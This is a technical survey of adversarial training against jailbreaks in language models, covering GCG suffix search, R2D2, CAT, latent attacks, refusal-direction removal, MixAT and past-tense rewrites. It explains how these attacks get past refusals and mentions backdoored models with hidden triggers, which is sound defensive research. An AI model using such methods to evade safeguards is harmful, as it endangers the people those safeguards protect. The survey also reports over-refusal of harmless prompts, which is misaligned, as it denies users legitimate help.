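One backward pass gives a direction for every pixel of an image at once, but for a prompt it gives only rough estimates of what each single-token replacement would do, and the algorithm has to test the promising ones. Harm also has no direct gradient, because the model samples its answer and a separate judge assesses it. Attack algorithms therefore use a substitute, usually the probability that the model starts its answer with a particular compliant sentence.

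A harmful prompt has many acceptable answers, unlike a picture of a seven, whose only correct label is "7". Kim and Kim found that training on a single stock refusal causes over-refusal. People also disagree about how to label some prompts.

The lack of small steps turns the attack into a search over strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of 20-token strings is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴.

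A computer that tested a billion strings a second would need about 10⁸⁵ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

A very large space can be easy to search. If each of 1,000 pixels can take 17 values, from 8 levels darker to 8 levels brighter, there are about 10¹²³⁰ possible images, but an algorithm can find a damaging one quickly because the effects of small pixel changes roughly add up. Searching over words is harder because replacing a token is a large change that can alter the effect of replacing any other token.

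### Early work on text classifiers

A practical search changes one token at a time. A 20-token string has only about a million single-token replacements (20 positions times 50,000 possible tokens), and a gradient can rank them.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this with characters, attacking a classifier that sorted news items into four topics. The classifier received each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it was. The gradient therefore contains a number g for every character that could stand in each position. Replacing character a with character b should raise the loss by about

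g_b − g_a.

The program ranks every possible replacement using one forward and one backward pass. It makes a promising replacement, recalculates the gradient and repeats, keeping the ten best partial solutions. Changing about 4 percent of the characters was usually enough to change the classifier's answer. In one item, replacing the last letter of "mood" moved a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday from world news to science and technology, with 95 percent confidence. People's accuracy fell only from 87.5 to 85.7 percent on the altered items, so the original labels mostly still applied.

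The researchers then compared several kinds of training. The figures are percentages.

| Added to training | Ordinary items misclassified | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27 | 98.16 |
| Character changes found by random trial | 8.60 | 95.63 |
| Perturbed character embeddings | 8.03 | 87.43 |
| HotFlip's character changes | 7.65 | 69.32 |

Training on real altered text helped most, but more than two thirds of attacks still succeeded. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training attack being weaker than the test attack. To save time, they made all the training changes at once from a single gradient, while the test attack recalculated the gradient after each change. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues' single-step training had failed against a multi-step attack.

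When attacks replaced whole words, the main problem was that a replacement could change the correct label. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review, for example, rightly changes the classifier's answer. To keep the labels correct, the researchers allowed a replacement only if the two words had the same part of speech and similar embeddings, and they barred changes to common function words. Under these rules, they could fool the classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2 percent of those it had classified correctly, which left hardly any attacks to train on.

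The perturbed embeddings in the table come from an earlier method. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) moved a text's word embeddings a short distance in the direction that most raised the loss, and trained the classifier to classify the text correctly anyway. They first rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because the network could otherwise have made them so large that the perturbation no longer mattered.

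Their aim was regularisation, which means discouraging a model from fitting accidental details of its training examples. They did not present the method as a defence, because an attacker who can only type cannot enter an altered embedding. On a standard set of film reviews, a version of the method that also learned from unlabelled reviews cut the error rate from 7.39 to 5.91 percent.

Their analysis also shows why words with nearby embeddings can differ in meaning. After ordinary training, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because the two words appear in the same kinds of sentence. Limiting the distance between embeddings can therefore still allow a change that reverses the label.

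### R2D2: suffix attacks inside refusal training

Attacks that add a string of odd tokens after a harmful request largely avoid the labelling problem, because the request itself is unchanged and normally stays harmful, so a refusal is still the right answer. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches for such suffixes. Like HotFlip, it uses gradients to shortlist single-token replacements. It then runs the model on the candidates and keeps the one that most raises the probability of a chosen compliant opening.

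Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built this search into refusal training. On one high-end graphics processor, GCG took about 20 minutes to find a suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters. Their training run used 8 attacks in each of 500 steps, so fresh searches would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours. Their method, R2D2, instead keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes and goes on improving the same suffixes as the model changes. Each training step works as follows:

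1. Draw 8 requests from the pool.
2. Improve each suffix with 5 rounds of GCG against the current model.
3. Calculate the losses on these requests and on ordinary conversations, and update the model.
4. Return the improved suffixes to the pool. Every 50 steps, replace a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

The loss has three parts. The "away" loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives the compliant opening. It is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only 0.01 when p is 0.01, so it has a strong effect only while the attack is working. The "toward" loss, −log p(refusal), trains the model to give one fixed refusal. The third part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmless conversations (the retain data), which keeps the model useful.

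The full run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered by R2D2 and two other 7-billion-parameter models. Zephyr comes from the same base model as R2D2 but was not trained to refuse. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat over several rounds of human red-teaming.

| Attack | How it finds prompts | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
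| GCG | Gradient search for a suffix | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten jailbreaks | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Human jailbreaks | Uses templates that people wrote | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| PAIR | A model revises its prompt after each answer | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | A model explores several lines of revision | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2 was very good at resisting the attack it had trained on but barely slowed TAP, which writes readable prompts. Llama 2 Chat shows the reverse pattern, though part of its resistance may reflect a general readiness to refuse, since the larger Llama 2 model also refused many of XSTest's harmless prompts. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need several different kinds of attack. AdvGame's results suggest the same, since its defender trained on readable attacks and resisted PAIR much better than it resisted attacks that use odd strings.

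The comparison with Zephyr also overstates what the suffixes contributed. Any training on refusals would have helped a model that had none, and there was no control model trained on the same requests without suffixes.

Mazeika and colleagues reported a small loss of helpfulness. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for another assistant built on the same family of models. But in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that R2D2 refused the prompt "Tell me a story". It answered when they asked politely whether it could tell them one, but it also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions.

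The harmful requests in R2D2's training were mostly commands, so the model seems to have learned to refuse commands. Many standard tests missed this because they present questions without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat, and R2D2 refused far less without that formatting. The ordinary conversations in its training evidently didn't correct the error, but harmless commands worded like the harmful ones might have, just as harmless boundary prompts do in other refusal training.

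The other obstacle was the amount of computation required. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for each R2D2 training example, compared with 20 for an attack that perturbs embeddings, a ratio of about 128. They put the ratio for a whole training run at 299, but they assume 2,000 training steps for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues describe 500.

Later researchers have mostly either applied gradients to something other than words or searched over words without gradients. Xhonneux and colleagues use gradients to attack embeddings, which can be changed in small steps, as images can. Projects such as AdvGame and GPT-Red have a language model write the attacks.

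### Model size and the balance of cost

Mądry and colleagues found that robust image classifiers need more capacity than ordinary ones. Redwood's small injury classifier, which failed to learn from its hardest examples, may also have had too little capacity. If so, adversarial training might work better as language models grow.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this mainly on classifiers, using models from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews and deciding which of two chat answers was less harmful. Classifiers let them compare a wide range of sizes, because even tiny models do well on most of these tasks before an attack. They also didn't need a judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

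Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, one model was more vulnerable than another about a fiftieth of its size. Results for chat models were also mixed. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models refused more reliably under attack, but Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six families of chat models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested attacks on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that larger models took more resources to attack without becoming correspondingly more robust.

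Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, so they needed fewer adversarial examples. They still used more computing power in total, because each example took more computation to create and to train on.

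Larger models were better at resisting attacks that differed slightly from those in training. The training attacks all put the odd string at the end of the text. When the researchers moved it to 90 percent of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones kept less. No model resisted reliably when the string was at the beginning.

The researchers also asked how much computing power an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2 percent of the time as the developer spends more on training. Their results roughly follow

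A = c × Dˢ,

where A is the attacker's computing power, D is the developer's, and c and s are constants for a given model. The exponent s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.6, for example, doubling D would multiply the A needed by 2⁰·⁶, or about 1.5. An attacker who also doubled their spending would then succeed more often than before.

However, attackers needed more computing power against larger models at any given level of training. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computing power than defending it. They are extrapolating from classifiers, and the scaling exponent was even less favourable to the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training.

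The figures for computing power are also based on searching for a new string for every input. A real attacker can reuse one string across many requests, which takes far less computing power per request. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, GCG suffixes optimised for many requests at once worked on Zephyr 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for suffixes made for a single request.

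## Perturbing embeddings and activations instead of words

Embeddings, unlike words, can change in small steps, so several groups leave the words of a harmful request alone and add a small calculated vector to each token's embedding. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, a 20-token request has about 82,000 numbers to adjust. One backward pass computes which direction to adjust each one, as it does for the pixels of an image.

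### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training, or CAT. Each harmful request in the training data comes with a harmful answer and a fixed refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that". One training step works as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings of the request's tokens.
2. Calculate how changing each number would affect the probability of the harmful answer, and move every number a small step in the direction that raises it.
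3. If a token's embedding has moved further than a set radius ε from where it started, pull it back to that distance. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
4. Keep the perturbation δ fixed, and adjust the model so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
5. Train on ordinary conversations as well, about seven for every harmful request, without perturbing them.

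Leaving out the weights on each part, the loss is

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(helpful answer | harmless prompt).

The middle term has no lower limit and, unlike R2D2's version, doesn't fade once the attack stops working. In the simplified model from earlier, with p now the probability of the harmful answer, it pushes p down with a strength of 1 − p, so when p is 0.01 the push is still at 99 percent of full strength. In early experiments the term dominated training, and models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore nearly switch it off once it passes a cut-off. They also tried R2D2's version, but found no setting that left the model both robust and useful.

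Their second method, CAPO, uses preference training and needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how strongly the attacked model prefers the refusal to the harmful answer, compared with the original model reading the unperturbed request. If h is the difference between the two log-ratios, the loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

With β at 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should be e², or about 7.4, times what it was in the original model. The loss also rises if h goes past the target, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

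The table shows percentages, each based on only 40 prompts, so one prompt changes a result by 2.5 percentage points. The harmless commands are written in the same style as the harmful requests.

| Model | Training | GCG attacks that succeeded | PAIR attacks that succeeded | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
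| Phi-3-mini | None | 25 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 90 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 0 |

CAT worked well against GCG's odd strings but did little against PAIR's readable prompts on two of the three models. R2D2 was also weak against PAIR, although it trained on real strings.

Most of the drop in GCG's success rate came from the perturbation itself. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma in the same way as CAPO but without attacks, the rate fell by only 2.5 points. With a single attack step instead of ten, it fell by 62.5 points. Mądry and colleagues had found that single-step training failed against a multi-step version of the same attack. Xhonneux and colleagues did not repeat that test, since they tried only GCG on their single-step model.

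### Which parts of the image method survive

| Part of the image method | What happens with embeddings |
|---|---|
| Small steps along a gradient | Works as it does for pixels |
| New attacks on the current model at every step | Works, and costs little |
| Training against every change an attacker may make | Lost, because attackers type words |
| Attacked examples keep their label | Assumed, because nobody can read a perturbed prompt |
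| One correct answer for each example | Imposed, by choosing a standard refusal |
| Attacks on examples of every class | Dropped, because the algorithm attacks only harmful requests |

The third row is the most serious loss, because a perturbed embedding usually matches no token. Xhonneux and colleagues mostly limit each shift to between 5 and 10 percent of the average embedding's length. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are 1.41 times that length apart, which is 14 to 28 times the limit. A shift within the limit will therefore rarely reach another token. Shifting the existing tokens also cannot add a suffix or rewrite the request as a story.

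Yet training on these perturbations also reduces the success of attacks made of words. Across several versions of Gemma, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with only four data points, so the exact correlation means little. Both attacks are designed to make a particular harmful answer more likely, so a model trained to resist one may also resist the other.

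### An explanation from in-context learning

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove a version of this transfer for a much simpler model. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Here the prompt contains N examples, each a list of numbers x with a value y that depends on x through a fixed linear rule. The model must predict y for a new x.

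The model has an embedding matrix and one attention layer, with no nonlinear steps. During training, an attacker moves the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, an attacker changes the last M examples themselves, by up to ρ each. The training and test attacks act in different places, as they do in CAT.

The exact training problem is too hard to solve, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on its loss, starting from a particular set of initial parameters. They prove that the trained model's error under attack is at most of the order of

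(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the embedding matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius lowers the bound.

The simplest case explains why. If each x is a single number and there are many examples, their solution multiplies the prediction that an ordinary model would make by

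σ²/(σ² + ε²).

With σ at 1, this factor is 0.99 for a radius of 0.1, 0.5 for a radius of 1 and 0.1 for a radius of 3. It shrinks the effect of tampering with the examples, but it shrinks the correct answer just as much. With a very large radius, the model predicts zero for everything, so it is robust to any attack but useless, like a chat model that refuses every prompt. The bound includes the error from this shrinkage in its constant, where it is easy to miss.

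The proof therefore shows that robustness can transfer from embeddings to inputs, but only for a linear model whose task does not involve refusals. An upper bound can also fall while the actual error stays the same.

The bound is smaller when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT's loss. The table shows, in percent, how often another model preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, and how often GCG succeeded.

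| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, with penalty | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

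In the runs with the penalty, Vicuna and Mistral gave much better answers and Llama 3.1 gave much worse ones. The penalty may not have caused the improvements, because the researchers also cut the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1 in those runs. A weaker push towards refusal would by itself preserve more of a model's usefulness. Making the penalty up to five times stronger had no consistent effect on either measure.

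*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about a different mismatch between training and test attacks. Its error bound grows with √M_test / M_train, where M_train and M_test are the numbers of examples that the attacker alters in training and testing. If these numbers are read as suffix lengths, then when attackers make their suffixes four times as long, the developer needs training suffixes only twice as long to keep the same bound. The result describes how the lengths grow together and doesn't show that training on 10-token suffixes is enough to stop a 100-token attack.

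Fu and colleagues tested the idea by training five open models on GCG suffixes rather than perturbed embeddings. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30 percent in every experiment. So a training attack can be weaker than the attack it protects against, at least when both add the same kind of string.

### Attacking the hidden layers

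A language model processes each token through dozens of layers, each of which outputs an updated vector called an activation. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues perturb these activations as well as the embeddings in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). They reason that the hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so one small shift there might imitate what many differently worded jailbreaks have in common.

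Their attack adds a separate perturbation at each of four layers spread through the network, each with its own size limit. It changes only the vectors at the prompt's tokens, not the answer's. The attack uses projected gradient descent to optimize all four perturbations together, making a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely. The model is then trained to refuse despite the perturbations.

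Earlier latent training was untargeted, meaning the attacker only steered the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others.

The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

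| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 0 |
| Refusals without perturbations | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Refusals with embedding and latent perturbations | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Refusal training without perturbations accounted for most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling. The perturbations helped most against PAIR, where refusal training without them had made the model slightly more vulnerable. They also lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. Since no Llama 3 model was trained with embedding perturbations alone, the table doesn't show how much of the benefit came from attacking the hidden layers.

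A separate experiment gives better evidence for perturbing the hidden layers. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors, which gave harmful answers whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, and trained them on prompts without the triggers. For one model, a reward model scored the answers to triggered prompts at −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 when the training included latent attacks. The latent attacks evidently reached a failure that none of the training prompts could have exposed.

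The method is hard to tune because the results depended on the dataset, the choice of layers and the size of the perturbation, and training was unstable without precautions. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand, including one that presented a request for weapon-making instructions as a question about school history.

### Removing the refusal direction

Calculating a new perturbation for every request still takes many passes through the model. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) replaces this search with one direction that takes little compute to calculate. The method, ReFAT, builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in many models depends largely on a single direction in the activations.

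To find it, the researchers average the activations for a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the result is r. They then remove the part of an activation h that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − (r · h) r.

If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model loses its clearest sign that the request is harmful but keeps everything else it has computed about the prompt.

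During training, ReFAT applies this removal to some of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway, so the model has to rely on other evidence of harm. ReFAT leaves harmless requests unchanged. The direction shifts as the model learns, so ReFAT recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs without this removal.

Yu and colleagues chose this perturbation because jailbreaks appear to have a similar effect. They compared activations before and after successful attacks by GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates. In all four cases, the average shift pointed away from the refusal direction far more than chance would explain. When they restored the lost component along that direction, nearly all the attacks stopped working. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because pushing a model towards refusal might stop an attack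 however the attack worked.

They also argue that removing the direction comes close to the worst possible perturbation. In their test, directions from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random ones. But random changes are a poor comparison, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with pixel noise.

The table gives results for Mistral 7B in percent. The last column counts forward and backward passes through the model for each training example.

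| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | XSTest harmless prompts refused | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 | 7.6 | – |
| Refusals only | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 | 11.6 | 2 |
| R2D2 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 44.6 | 20.0 | 2,572 |
| CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 67.2 | 16.4 | 22 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 11.6 | 2.5 |

ReFAT was the most robust, and it refused no more harmless prompts than training on the same data without the removal. But that data included 150 prompts from XSTest itself, so over-refusal on other prompts could be higher. On Llama 3, ReFAT defended better against PAIR than CAT and latent training did, but slightly worse than both against GCG.

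Some GCG attacks still worked, often by making the model switch to Italian or very colloquial English. The harmless requests used to find the refusal direction were in standard English, and the researchers suggest using more varied ones.

### MixAT: perturbing prompts that are already disguised

CAT searches close to the plain request, but a jailbreak may be far from it. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) therefore also searches around reworded requests. In about half of the training batches, a language model first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the algorithm then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten prompt. In the rest, it perturbs the embeddings of the plain requests.

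The researchers also use a stricter measure of success, in which they run seven kinds of attack on each request and count the request as a failure if any of them works. If three attacks each succeed on a different 10 percent of requests, their average success rate is 10 percent, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 30 percent.

The table gives this worst-case rate on 40 harmful requests, together with over-refusal on XSTest, in percent.

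| Training | Any attack succeeded: Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Harmless refused: Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| CAT | 67.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 47.6 |
| Rewritten prompts only | 77.5 | 70 | 85 | 6.0 | 15.6 | 28.4 |
| MixAT | 15 | 25 | 15 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 7.5 | 15 | 5 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 53.2 |

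Combining rewrites with perturbations made the models much more robust than using either alone. Applying the perturbation to the rewritten prompt also helped. A version that trained on rewritten prompts and perturbed plain prompts separately had worst-case rates of 22.5 percent on Zephyr and 37.5 percent on Llama 3. MixAT did better on both models, but only by three to five requests.

Targeting the current model with the attacks also mattered. When Dékány and colleagues instead prepared all the attacks in advance against the original model, the worst-case rate on Llama 3 rose to 52.5 percent.

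The Llama 3 and Qwen models trained with MixAT refused about six in ten of XSTest's harmless prompts, which would be unacceptable in most chat assistants. A released Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training had a worst-case rate of 40 percent but refused only 36.4 percent of those prompts, so MixAT isn't clearly the better choice for Llama 3.

Training Zephyr cost about $11 with MixAT, $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2. MixAT was cheaper than CAT because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, even though each step took longer. Counting passes overstates the savings from embedding attacks. By Xhonneux and colleagues' count, CAT needs several hundred times fewer passes than R2D2, but it was only about ten times cheaper to run. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly found that their method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

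### WARDEN: more weight on the hardest attacks

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over the harmful examples in a batch, so a few attacks that still work can disappear among many that fail. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the attacks and change the average. Their method, WARDEN, gives each example a weight proportional to

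e^(loss/τ).

Suppose three attacked prompts have losses of 0, 1 and 2. With τ at 10, their weights are 30, 33 and 37 percent, close to the equal weights of an ordinary average. With τ at 1, they are 9, 24 and 67 percent. WARDEN limits how far the weights can be from equal, and adjusts τ during training to find the weights within that limit that give the highest average loss.

The table compares each method with and without WARDEN, in percent. Attack success is the average over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

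| Base method and model | Attack success without | Attack success with | Harmless commands refused without | Harmless commands refused with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO, Zephyr 7B | 22.6 | 12.1 | 2.5 | 52.5 |
| CAPO, Mistral 7B | 44.1 | 20.6 | 2.5 | 5 |
| CAT, Mistral 7B | 10.0 | 5.8 | 0 | 5 |
| CAT, Llama 3 8B | 6.3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| MixAT, Llama 3 8B | 3.1 | 1.3 | 10 | 0 |

WARDEN helped most where many attacks still worked against the base method. On Zephyr, however, CAPO with WARDEN refused half of a set of very simple harmless commands. A second version of WARDEN, which learned τ gradually, stopped every attack on Llama 3 with CAT but refused 35 percent of the commands.

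The weighting needs careful control. When Zhang and colleagues kept τ fixed in a test with CAPO on Mistral, the attack success rate was 53.6 percent, higher than with an ordinary average. Their tests omit PAIR and TAP, which are the kind of readable attack that CAT handles worst. Giving hard examples more weight can't help with attacks that resemble nothing in the training data.

### Beyond the first words of a refusal

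Training on a fixed refusal teaches the model what to write after "Sorry", but not what to do once it has begun to comply. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always switches to a refusal after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that the model's behaviour at each point in an answer is independent of its behaviour at other points. In a real network the same parameters control behaviour at every point, so refusal training may still have some effect after a compliant opening.

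Their experiments suggest that the effect is small. After adversarial training on standard refusals, Qwen2.5-14B often complied or wrote broken text when they supplied the first few tokens of a compliant answer.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead train the model on its own failures. The model answers a disguised request, and a frozen copy is given the same answer with the original request, which it would normally refuse. At each token, training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy. If the answer has begun "Sure, here is", the copy's probabilities can still steer it back towards a refusal. Models trained this way refused or deflected more often after a compliant opening, at every length tested, and fewer attacks succeeded overall. They report that over-refusal remains a problem.

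### Over-refusal and the size of the perturbation

It is unclear how much over-refusal these methods cause, because measurements differ widely. Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3 refused 3.4 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts after CAT, while Dékány and colleagues found 51.6 percent. The two groups trained their own versions and tested them differently, so a developer can't choose a method by comparing over-refusal figures from different papers.

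The radius of the perturbation is one likely cause. Too small a radius makes the training attacks weak, but if the radius is too large, the model may process a perturbed harmful request much like a harmless one, and training it to refuse the first also teaches it to refuse the second. Developers can't see when a perturbation is too large, so they have to find the radius by training several models and testing each one.

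Published settings are of limited help. Xhonneux and colleagues give a radius of 0.1 for Gemma in their main text but list 0.3 for its CAT run in their appendix. They also say in the main text that larger radii make Gemma more robust and less useful, but they describe the opposite trend in the appendix. At one end of the range they tried, the model was robust but had no measurable usefulness left.

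MixAT stores what the model has learned in a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which developers can scale up or down after training. On Zephyr, scaling the adapter by a factor between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of ability, while factors above 1 led to heavy over-refusal.

The choice of which prompts to attack may matter as much as the radius. The methods in this section attack only harmful requests, so nothing in training keeps the model from refusing a harmless prompt that lies slightly closer to the harmful ones. An algorithm could use the same amount of compute to search for the perturbation most likely to make the model refuse a harmless prompt, and train the model to answer despite it. Self-RedTeam and IH-Challenge already do the equivalent with words.

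## Generated prompts that widen training coverage

Perturbation methods search close to the harmful requests already in the training set. A model that refuses one of these requests may still answer when a user asks for the same harm in a form far from all of them, such as another tense or language. Some researchers therefore use generative models to write new harmful prompts, in addition to perturbing existing ones.

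### Requests in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewrites of each request and counted the attack as successful if any rewrite drew a harmful answer. They then repeated the test with the future tense. The table shows the success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

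| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

The 20 attempts explain only part of the difference, since a single rewrite worked on GPT-4o 57 percent of the time. Under a stricter judge, Llama 3 70B, the past-tense success rate on GPT-4o was 65 percent. The rewrites worked most often on R2D2, whose adversarial training used mostly commands.

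Refusals carry over between languages better than between tenses, according to earlier work that Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite. They suggest that a model represents the same request in two languages with similar internal vectors but has to represent different tenses differently. Refusals can still carry over poorly to languages with little training data. *PAST2HARM* (2026), a later paper on multimodal models, attributes the tense gap to refusal data that consists mostly of present-tense requests.

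Adding past-tense examples to the training data closed this gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They also varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data.

| Share of refusals in training | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Borderline harmless prompts refused |
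|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

Among the models that stopped every attack, the one that refused the fewest harmless prompts still refused seven times as many as the original. The training mixture contained ordinary conversations but no harmless questions about the past chosen to resemble the harmful ones. Their absence matters because a question about how people once did something is often just a history question, so rewriting a harmful request in the past tense can change its correct label. The harmless test prompts shared topics with the harmful ones but not their tense, so the model could refuse harmless history questions more often than the rates in the table.

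### Two sources of error

A developer who finds the past-tense gap can patch it, but then has to find the next one. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem. The aim, as with image classifiers, is to minimise the average worst-case loss:

R = E[ max_δ L(x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a harmful prompt, y is a harmful answer to it, and the average covers all the harmful prompts and answers that occur in real language. A developer can't calculate this average, so they use a training set instead.

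Adversarial training can fall short in two ways. The algorithm may miss the worst perturbation of a training prompt, which more attack steps can help with, or the training set may lack whole kinds of prompt. If 30 percent of harmful requests take forms missing from the training set, and the model answers all of those requests, its failure rate on harmful requests is at least 30 percent, however thoroughly the algorithm searches around the prompts it has.

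### More data for robust image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into the shortage of data first. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simple case in which each image is a list of d numbers. The two classes have opposite center points, with coordinates about 1 in size, and each image is its class's center plus random noise of size σ on every number.

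A classifier can take its weights from the average of n training images, after flipping the signs of one class. A typical new image then gets a score of about d. An attacker who may shift every number by ε can lower that score by ε times the total size of the weights. Noise of about σ/√n remains in each weight after averaging, so when noise dominates, the attack fails only if

ε × d × σ/√n < d, which means n > ε²σ².

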